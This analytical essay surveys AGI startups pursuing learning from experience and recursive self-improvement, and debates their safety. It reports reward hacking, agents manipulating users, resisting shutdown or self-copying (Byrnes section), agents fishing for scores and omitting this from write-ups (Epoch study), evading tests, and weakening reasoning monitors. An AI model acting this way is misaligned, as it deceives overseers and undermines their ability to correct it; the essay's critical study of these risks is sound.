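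They propose agents that learn over one continuous stream of experience lasting years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. These agents would act through software, sensors and machines as well as text, and might reason in some form other than human language. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning they come from measured consequences. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports that it was good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe on paper is prejudging it. Grounded rewards let an agent discover a recipe that no expert would have approved.

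Sutton is the blunter of the two about language models. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he has called large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence. He set out his own route to it in a lecture at MIT in May 2026.

### What AlphaZero did, and why games suited it

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is the best precedent for learning without human data. It learned chess, shogi and Go given only the rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, says this record is why people take Ineffable's plans seriously.

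AlphaZero's neural network looked at a position and produced a probability *p* for each legal move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search used these numbers to explore promising lines of play and arrived at better move probabilities, π. AlphaZero picked a move from π and continued playing against itself until the game ended with a result *z*. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this error, leaving aside a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large:

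(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win. The second shrinks as its first guesses come closer to the moves the search selected. A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to learn from. No person had to judge any move, because the rules determined who won.

People usually cite AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version, as evidence that human data holds a system back. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the investment firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin write that dropping human games raised the system's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points above an opponent should lose about one game in 1,800.

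But AlphaGo made most of that gain while still learning from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper, also gives a rating for AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm and network as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games first. Master reached 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, so it accounted for more than three quarters of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero did beat Master by 89 games to 11, so learning from scratch was at least no handicap in Go. That is remarkable, but it is a weaker result than Sequoia's account suggests.

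Go also suits this method unusually well. Its rules are complete, a computer can simulate a game with very little computation, and every game ends with an exact score. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A system learning medicine this way would have to treat patients, wait months or years for results and then decide how to weigh a longer life against more pain. Silver and Sutton admit that game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards. They argue that this is now possible because agents can use computers and because the world offers many signals that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy use and sales.

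### Ineffable's superlearner

Ineffable calls its planned system a superlearner. According to Huang and Lin, it will have no pretraining and nothing to imitate, and will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". It is supposed to start with elementary motor skills, then rediscover language, science and mathematics before surpassing them.

This is much more radical than the essay's plan. Silver and Sutton want experience to outgrow human data, but they also write about building on today's foundations, and they let an agent use a language model to plan. Their main example of the new era is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience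 can take a system well past its human examples, but it doesn't show that a system should do without them.

EQT Ventures, another of Ineffable's investors, answers that evolution had no intelligence to imitate either. It produced minds that can do mathematics on about 20 watts, with survival as the only feedback. This shows that intelligence can arise without a teacher, but not that a company could reproduce the process, which took billions of years and a whole planet. A child is also born with a brain already shaped by evolution, while the superlearner would have to learn from scratch what humans get from both evolution and childhood.

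Much therefore depends on the simulated world, because an agent can't learn from it anything the programmers left out. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but in a simulation it would find whatever laws the programmers had put in. This would be an impressive test of the agent, but physicists would learn nothing from it. To discover new physics or new medicines, the agent would need real experiments, which are slow. Mathematics is different because an agent can test its proofs with a proof checker alone, and the new theorems it proves are also true outside the simulation.

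Language is a harder case because an agent alone in a world has nobody to talk to. The simulation would probably need many agents with reasons to communicate, and even then they might invent a language nobody else understands. Ineffable's recruits suggest that it is considering this approach. Kahn reported in September that Wojciech Czarnecki, who will oversee its science team, studied how groups of agents learn to cooperate and compete, including in a video game version of capture the flag. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was among the first to use AI to discover new learning algorithms.

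Ineffable has not published its design, but Sutton has described one of his own with the same aim. *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes an agent in which every part keeps learning. The agent picks out a feature of its surroundings, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns how to do it, learns to predict what happens when it does, and uses the prediction in its plans. A robot might pick out doorways, practise reaching them, learn what lies beyond and then plan a route through a building. By repeating these steps, an agent could build up its own concepts without reading any human text. It would also set itself goals that no person had chosen or perhaps even noticed, which makes it more pressing to know what such an agent is trying to achieve.

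### Rewards that users can correct

Silver and Sutton admit that their approach increases some risks. An agent that acts on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in, and one that doesn't think in human terms may be harder to understand. Developers can read a language model's written reasoning, though it is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. A superlearner might not produce any reasoning that people can read.

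Silver and Sutton's main safety proposal is a reward that adapts. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. A second neural network, the reward function, combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one number, and the agent learns to increase that number. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the reward function to increase satisfaction. If the agent makes the user walk until they're exhausted, the user complains and steps count for less. Silver and Sutton claim that a reward function that misses what people want "can often be incrementally corrected" through trial and error. They apply this to the thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth to do it, arguing that their system would detect signs of human concern and change its goal before that happened.

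The most detailed published reply is *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* by Steven Byrnes (2025), who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents like these and that they will need long-term goals, but he thinks the safety plan would fail because an agent can raise its reward in ways nobody intended. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could strap the tracker to a machine that shakes paint. A stronger agent could force the user to exercise and stop them from switching it off. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could then threaten or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes argues that a clever way of choosing among possible reward functions is no use if all of them are dangerous.

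The agent may also come to want something other than its reward. It plans using its own learned estimate of how good an outcome would be, and the true reward corrects this estimate only after the agent has acted. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. They would find it very rewarding, but they judge the plan bad beforehand, so they never experience the reward that could change their minds. This is admirable in a person, but in an AI the same gap between estimate and reward could lead it to copy itself onto other computers or rewrite its own reward function, and a correction afterwards would come too late.

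Silver and Sutton can fairly reply that researchers fix such faults all the time. If a simulated boat scores points by going round in circles, they change the scoring and train it again. Byrnes accepts that this works and expects it to keep working for quite a while. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because the agent will then plan around the programmers as it would any other obstacle. The decisive weakness in the proposal is that trial and error, like early release, can't correct faults that an AI deliberately hides.

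*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a shorter critique of the essay, adds that misleading feedback can push a reward function further off course, and that continual learning may simply make a system better at pursuing a flawed objective.

Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to limit how fast an AI can improve itself if it learns from physical experience, since a new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials. This is a good point about the agents in their essay, but it applies much less to Ineffable, because training an agent in simulation is partly a way to avoid the slow pace of the real world. AlphaZero, for example, played millions of simulated games within a working day.

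### Whether good conduct in simulation would last

Language models have one safety advantage that a superlearner would lack. Because they learn by copying human text, they pick up human habits of politeness and cooperation. Byrnes therefore takes a language model's kindness as some evidence that it isn't hiding hostility. An agent that has only ever pursued rewards doesn't pick up these habits from human text, so it could learn exactly what people want and feel without caring about them at all. Unless somebody invents new techniques, he says, we could be "all-but-certain" that such an agent was only acting kind.

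The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because nobody has built an agent of this kind. His reasoning rests on how the algorithms work and on comparisons with people who lack social instincts. But Ineffable is proposing to build such an agent, and neither the essay nor its investors' announcements explain where concern for people would come from. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* states that the firm "pushed hard on governance" before investing and was impressed by Silver's answers, but does not report any of them.

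Simulation offers some protection. Developers can watch how an agent treats weaker agents, give it chances to cheat and rerun the same scene with small changes, without hurting anyone. An agent trained without human data also starts with no knowledge of people, computers or safety tests, so at first it can hardly plan to deceive its developers. It might also learn to cooperate by living among other agents, as humans evolved to do.

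But evolution also produced parasites. Byrnes argues that an agent which learns to cooperate in the 95 per cent of situations where cooperating benefits it will not necessarily cooperate in the other 5 per cent. Developers could simulate the other 5 per cent too, but they could never be sure they had covered all such situations that a superintelligence would find in the real world. The agent would also have to learn about people before it could do useful work, so tests in simulation would have the same limit as tests of Sutskever's 15-year-old.

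Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. Byrnes quotes a talk in which Sutton asked why people already feared AIs that "don't even exist yet". This is a weak answer because the essay predicts what such AIs will be able to do. Silver takes the danger more seriously. He has called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

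### AMI Labs and planning under constraints

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, shares Silver's doubts about language models but gives trial and error a much smaller role. He set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while still at Meta. The central component is a world model, which predicts how each possible action would change the current state of the world. A person who sees a cup at the edge of a table knows it would fall if pushed, without having to try it a thousand times. LeCun wants machines to acquire this kind of knowledge mostly by observation, for example by watching video.

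LeCun's world model turns its input into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change, because predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To act, the system uses the world model to predict where several possible sequences of actions would lead, scores the results with a cost function and carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with world models, so they differ from LeCun more over how a machine should learn than over how it should use its knowledge.

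LeCun calls this objective-driven AI, and the title of his 2024 lecture at Harvard says the systems would be "steerable and safe". He argues that they would be safe because the cost function can include guardrails as well as the task. A household robot asked to fetch a knife would assign a very high cost to any plan that brings the blade near a person, and would choose a different plan. The guardrails apply to every plan the robot considers, whereas a language model's training only makes harmful answers less likely.

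For harms that engineers can measure, this is an advantage. A limit on how fast a robot arm may move near people is easy to write down and test. A rule such as "Do not deceive anyone" is much harder, because some part of the system has to recognise deception in an abstract prediction of the future, and it will have learned to do so from examples. The planner then searches for the lowest-cost plan, which may be harmful in a way that the world model failed to predict or the guardrail failed to recognise. A better planner will find more of these mistakes. LeCun's design also includes a trainable part that estimates future costs, so Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton applies here too: learned estimates can diverge from the intended goal in new situations. Byrnes had published a critique of LeCun's paper before the one of Silver and Sutton, under almost the same title.

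### Flapping Airplanes and learning from less

Flapping Airplanes has the narrower research aim of training AI with far less data and computing power. Humans show that this is possible. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as many. But the child has also had years of sight, touch and movement, as well as whatever evolution built into the brain.

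The company's public case is mainly economic, and its founders are not known to have made a safety claim comparable to Silver's or LeCun's. A possible argument for safety is that nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, but a company could check a much smaller training set and leave out instructions for making weapons or examples of deceit. However, removing most of the dangerous material may be enough to stop today's models from learning it well, while a learner that needs few examples might work it out from the few papers that remain. Efficiency also doesn't by itself give a system better aims, and cheap training would let many more groups build powerful AI, including ones that no regulator is watching.

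### Whether language models have hit a limit

By late 2026, language models had proved long-open conjectures, and the proofs weren't in any training set. The idea of a human ceiling is therefore false if it means that a system which starts from human text can never go beyond human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton themselves made a more careful claim, that imitating people "in isolation" was unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. The labs no longer rely on imitation alone. They also train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, so no human rater has to recognise a good move. *Experience Is More Than Reward* credits this method with agents that can work through long tasks, and counts it as support for Silver and Sutton's essay. The progress of 2026 is therefore good evidence for learning from experience,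 but not for Ineffable's decision to discard human data. Starting from text seems to have given these models a broad knowledge of the world that AlphaZero never had, and experience then improved them further.

Mathematics and programming are also the subjects most like Go, because a computer can check the result quickly. Success in them doesn't show whether the same models can learn a job over several years or handle objects as well as a child can, where Sutton and LeCun expect them to fall short. If those abilities need a new design, AGI could be further off than the mathematical results suggest. It could also arrive with little warning, because a company that found the right design might not show it to anyone until it worked. Silver and Sutton called the move to learning from experience "imminent" in 2025, while Huang and Lin, who have invested in it, describe the timeline to superintelligence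 only as "uncertain".

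## Automating AI research: Recursive Superintelligence and the case for taking part

Ineffable and AMI Labs have each chosen the kind of learner they want to build, whereas Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) wants AI to find the design. Its founders think the quickest way to superintelligence is to build AI that does AI research. One of them, Jeff Clune, argues that people who worry about the dangers should help build it.

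AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does better research, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

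GV sums up Recursive's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code". The company plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. GV says the company's first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs". Richard Socher, the chief executive, calls the system a Eureka machine and said in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that it would eventually make nearly all of humanity's future inventions.

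### How the loop works

In automated research, an AI agent repeats a short cycle. It reads the existing code and earlier results, proposes a change, and runs an experiment to test it. A program then scores the result. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small public example, autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. A text file sets out what the agent should do, what it must not change and when to stop (Fortune, 2026). Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods that Google and others have used for years to search automatically for better model designs. But AutoML doesn't use an agent that can read research papers and form hypotheses.

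A loop like Karpathy's improves a model without improving the researcher. It becomes recursive only when the improved system carries out the next round of research. To see the arithmetic behind an intelligence explosion, suppose an AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The generations take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months, however many there are. More generally, if the first generation takes time *T* and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time before it, the total stays below *T*/(1 − *r*).

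The result changes if part of the work can't be sped up. Suppose training runs that a cleverer researcher could not shorten take up six of the first 12 months. The generations then take 12 months, 9 months, 7.5 months and so on, never less than 6, and only two fit into two years. Socher himself appeals to limits like this, saying in an interview that self-improvement is "on a spectrum" because the system still needs computing power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*). Even this slower self-improvement could matter a great deal to competitors, because the first company to achieve it could keep extending its lead (The Next Web, 2026).

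### Open-ended search and the Darwin Gödel Machine

A search that keeps only its best result can get stuck, because a system sometimes has to get slightly worse before it can get much better. Open-ended search therefore keeps an archive of varied solutions, including mediocre ones, and can return to any of them.

Several of Recursive's staff helped to build a well-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests whether each change helps instead. Clune co-wrote the paper, and GV says four of his co-authors work at Recursive.

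The system started with a single coding agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the search program picked a parent from the archive. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring but gave every agent some chance. The parent read the logs of its test results, proposed one new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new agent took a coding test. It joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

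The researchers used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes problems in existing Python projects, and in Polyglot, it mostly writes programs from scratch in several languages. They also tested the best agent with a different underlying model, or on the benchmark it had not evolved on.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
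| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last four rows suggest that the agents had found generally useful features, not just tricks for one test. But the highest scorer among dozens of agents owes part of its score to luck, so a search needs a fresh test at the end. The winner scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, compared with 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark.

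The most important test of recursion compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made every change. That version improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the better agents were also better at making improvements. The evidence that the archive helped is weaker. The best agent descended from two agents that scored worse than their parents, but the version without an archive always built on its latest agent, even a bad one. Zhang and colleagues didn't show that an archive beats keeping the best agent so far.

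The underlying model never changed. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best attempt. They could not change the rules for picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems that can edit their own procedure for making changes. Another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). None of these systems trains a more intelligent successor, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work because of the cost.

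Rainbow teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same kind of archive to look for a model's failures. The archive is a grid, with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. One square might hold a request for help with fraud that the attacker disguises as fiction. One model rewrites a prompt from the grid, the target model answers it, and a third model judges whether the answer is more harmful than the one produced by the square's current prompt. If so, the new prompt replaces the current one. This produces a broad collection of attacks, whereas a search for the single most effective attack might find the same weakness repeatedly. Developers can use the collection to retrain the target.

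### What Recursive has shown

Recursive had published no concrete technical results when it came out of secrecy in May 2026. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive will run its research system on Amazon's computers under a multi-year deal worth $410 million, nearly two thirds of what Recursive had raised. In the announcement, Socher said the system "can outperform years of human optimization". Amazon supports this claim with the best results so far on the NanoGPT Speedrun, NanoChat and SOL-ExecBench benchmarks.

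These benchmarks reward speed. In the NanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as quickly as possible. NanoChat is a similar challenge with a small chatbot, and SOL-ExecBench scores how fast short programs run on a graphics chip. Human contestants have made real discoveries this way. In October 2024, for instance, a new training method called Muon cut the NanoGPT time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

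Beating a record that took people two years to reach is less impressive than doing two years of work, because contestants publish their code. A newcomer can start from everyone else's improvements and needs only one more to take the lead. Amazon's announcement doesn't include the margins by which Recursive beat the records or the cost of the attempt.

Other companies' models can also do this kind of work. Prime Intellect tested 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT task in 153 runs, some lasting eight days, and its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that agents beat the company's human baseline. Recursive's results therefore don't show that it is ahead of the established labs. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that methods from such contests would help in training real models. A method that speeds up training for a small model may not do so for one a thousand times larger.

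Recursive's coding model Flint is better evidence that the system is useful. *Introducing Flint* describes a model with 40 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, that leads its size class on several coding benchmarks. A small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, and the Eureka machine helped with nearly every part. That is quick for a new company, but it is hard to tell how much the machine contributed because nobody has tried to build Flint with the same people and ordinary coding agents. Flint is also an ordinary kind of product, well below the frontier, and there is no sign yet that it speeds up Recursive's next round of research.

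### Research without a score

Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do the less tidy parts of AI research. In the first, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method recently invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

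On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for this and excluding gains from mere repetition. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's technique gave no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable described in its notes as fishing "for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

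Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. So the models struggled both to come up with the idea and to make it work once it was known. However, Epoch tested only one invention and expects rapid progress.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and one about detecting when data has changed. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' write-ups as they would submissions to a leading conference.

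Both papers failed, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They had also started with ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

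AI reviewers pointed out to both agents many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher would have started again. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures.

The sample is tiny. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves, both of which could have made them harsher. Still, a paper that scores 1 out of 6 is far from acceptance, and the AI reviewers mostly agreed that the work fell short.

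The agents also misbehaved in different ways. Epoch's agents had a score to raise, and they inflated it. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no score and found no significant cheating, though the agents abandoned bold claims too easily. This comparison rests on a handful of runs, but it is consistent with how a score guides a search. With a score, an agent can see at once whether a change helped, so it can make a thousand poor guesses and keep the one that worked. An agent working on an open question has no such signal. It has to decide what would count as an answer, whether a failed experiment refutes the idea or was just a bad experiment, and when to start over. Each mistake wastes days, and nothing in the loop corrects it.

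This may matter less than it seems if most progress in AI comes from raising well-defined scores, but Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much does. Salvaggio reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI assistance. Developers might also train agents on the judgements of AI reviewers, which would turn an open question into a scored one. That would require reviewers that can recognise good research, and these reviewers judged only two papers, both bad. Current agents can speed up AI research a good deal, but the evidence that they can direct it is poor. Both studies used models from mid-2026, so this could change quickly.

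### Clune's reasons for building it

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers and has "deep empathy" for people who fear self-improving AI. He gives three reasons for building it anyway: the benefits outweigh the risks, someone will build it regardless, and the same methods can make AI safer.

Clune thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, give everyone a personal education and stop the destruction of ecosystems. He concludes that it will probably do much more good than harm, but he gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry, because human extinction would be permanent, while the benefits would still be available after a delay.

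About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean that those people died. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Clune could fairly reply that nobody knows whether a year's delay would reduce the risk that much, but he needs an estimate of the reduction to support his argument, and a list of benefits doesn't provide one.

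#### Would it be built anyway?

Clune thinks humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, and recent events support him. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the leading labs are pursuing it and say it is near. OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to do the later training of a smaller model. Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement had not been achieved but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", according to The Decoder. These companies would continue this work even if Recursive closed.

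But "somebody will build it" leaves open when and how. Recursive tells investors that it has found the fastest path to superintelligence. If that is true, its work leaves less time to prepare for the danger. If the established labs would get there just as soon without it, Recursive does little harm by taking part, but it also has little influence over how they do it. Clune's argument requires Recursive to improve safety without speeding up development. That is possible, for example if rivals adopt its safety methods and ignore its research methods, but it seems unlikely for a company that promises investors speed. Founders who could stay out but join because they expect others to build it anyway also help make that prediction come true.

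Socher adds that slowing down wouldn't work. He told Fortune that a pause observed by every company would keep the current leader in front, that other countries would not stop until they were ahead, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. He is right that a leader may have selfish reasons to want a pause, but a startup that is behind has equally selfish reasons to oppose one. His claim about surveillance is also hard to reconcile with his reassurance that self-improving AI can't run away because it needs computing power. If it needs large amounts, governments can enforce a ban by monitoring data centres, without monitoring personal computers.

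#### Does one more careful developer lower the risk?

Clune writes that since the technology is coming, "the best and brightest minds" who care about safety should work on it. A careful company could lower the risk by reaching superintelligence before a careless one, or by inventing safeguards that others copy. It could also raise the risk by adding a competitor and giving the others a reason to hurry. Recursive is unlikely to displace OpenAI or Anthropic soon, so its contribution to safety depends mainly on what others learn from it. Rainbow teaming is a good precedent for this, but researchers developed it before Recursive existed, and they could do such work without also building the dangerous system.

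The argument also depends on the developer staying careful. Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and expand its efforts "as needed", but like Safe Superintelligence's promise to keep safety ahead, this sets no threshold that an outsider could check. Socher, who runs the company, dismisses the feared outcomes as "very elaborate, very creative sci-fi scenarios", which is hard to reconcile with Clune's sleepless nights. He expects the market to deal with misalignment, because a company that spent billions on a misaligned AI would turn it off. Lichtenberg observes that this assumes the AI can be turned off. It also assumes that the company notices the fault and that the fault costs the company money, rather than somebody else.

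#### Can oversight keep pace?

Clune's most original reason is that self-improving systems can also improve safety. Rainbow teaming and related methods search for failures faster than people can, and developers can then fix what they find. Newer evidence comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents at Anthropic that beat human researchers at the alignment problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Alignment research has more promising ideas than people to test them, so such agents could help a great deal.

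Much of safety, however, can't be scored the way that problem can. Rainbow teaming finds only the failures that its judge can recognise, and it can't be relied on to expose a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Socher has described how easily a system can satisfy the wrong measure. In his example, an AI told to raise a customer satisfaction score could create a million bots to call the company's hotline and give it five out of five. If told to use real customers, it could give each caller a $1,000 gift certificate.

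He is still confident of keeping control, because "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the AI improves. But GV, his investor, says the system learns to write its own benchmarks. If it does, people no longer define everything it aims at, and they would have to check the benchmarks as well as the changes.

Zhang and colleagues took sensible precautions with their system, running every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and recording in the archive where each change came from. They found no harmful behaviour, but warned that a benchmark that leaves out safety could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next, and that the code might become too complex for people to understand.

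A person can read 80 changes, but a commercial system might make thousands. If each accepted change has an independent chance *q* of introducing a serious fault that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one such fault after *n* changes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a thousand, that is about 8 per cent after 80 changes and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. Review therefore has to become more reliable as automated research gets faster. AI reviewers could help with the volume, but Epoch's researchers had to check the agents' results by hand because the write-ups were misleading.

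A company could slow the loop down enough for people to follow it. Noeri, the Stanford professors' startup, has a person approve every change. Doing this would work against Recursive's design, which is meant for speed, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that companies have strong incentives to take people out of the loop. Clune's essay doesn't say which decisions people should keep. Zhang and colleagues suggest another safeguard, a part of the system that can't be modified and can halt the rest. This part would have to keep evaluating successors that improve while it stays the same.

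## The case against founding more AGI companies

Clune believes that a careful newcomer can make superintelligence safer. Others believe that each new company with this goal adds to the danger, whatever its founders intend. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, which means making it pursue the aims its developers intend.
2. The more competitors there are, the less time each can spend on caution.
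3. Even a company founded for safety draws talent and money into the race.
4. Founding another one therefore makes a catastrophe more likely.

Even a cautious founder can speed up AGI development. A researcher may leave a large lab because it is moving too fast and start a company to do better, but competition from the new company may give the old lab a reason to move even faster.

### Who holds this view

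Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the most uncompromising position. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the book's website, they reject the idea that well-intentioned developers should race to build it first. They write that Chernobyl's operators had a safety manual and a reactor that physicists understood, while AI engineers have neither. They add that good intentions can't make up for this, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they want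 even SSI to shut down.

Some critics think no team using anything like modern methods could build AGI safely, so to them it hardly matters whether competition makes developers careless. They think a new company does harm by bringing AGI closer and by being one more group that somebody has to stop. The effect of competition on caution matters more to people who think a careful developer has a reasonable chance of success.

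Many more people have endorsed a milder position, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The nonprofit released the statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and it has more than 71,000 signatures. The signers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, 2026). Russell described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers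 think could cause extinction.

Such a ban would stop SSI, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence from pursuing their stated goal, but it might not affect AMI Labs or Discovery Loop. The statement contains nothing about how many companies there should be, and someone could sign it while believing that ten careful labs are safer than three. It is therefore good evidence that many experts accept the premise about alignment, but little evidence about the other two premises.

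### What the labs concede about alignment

Senior people at the leading labs also say that alignment is unsolved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

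Pachocki explains why the two main methods fall short. Developers can reward a model for behaving well in training, but this may not carry over to situations the training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can also build on the decent conduct a model has picked up from human text, but a model under heavy pressure to reach very hard goals may learn to bend its principles until they permit whatever works. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's written reasoning, which Pachocki says is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can work out more without writing it down.

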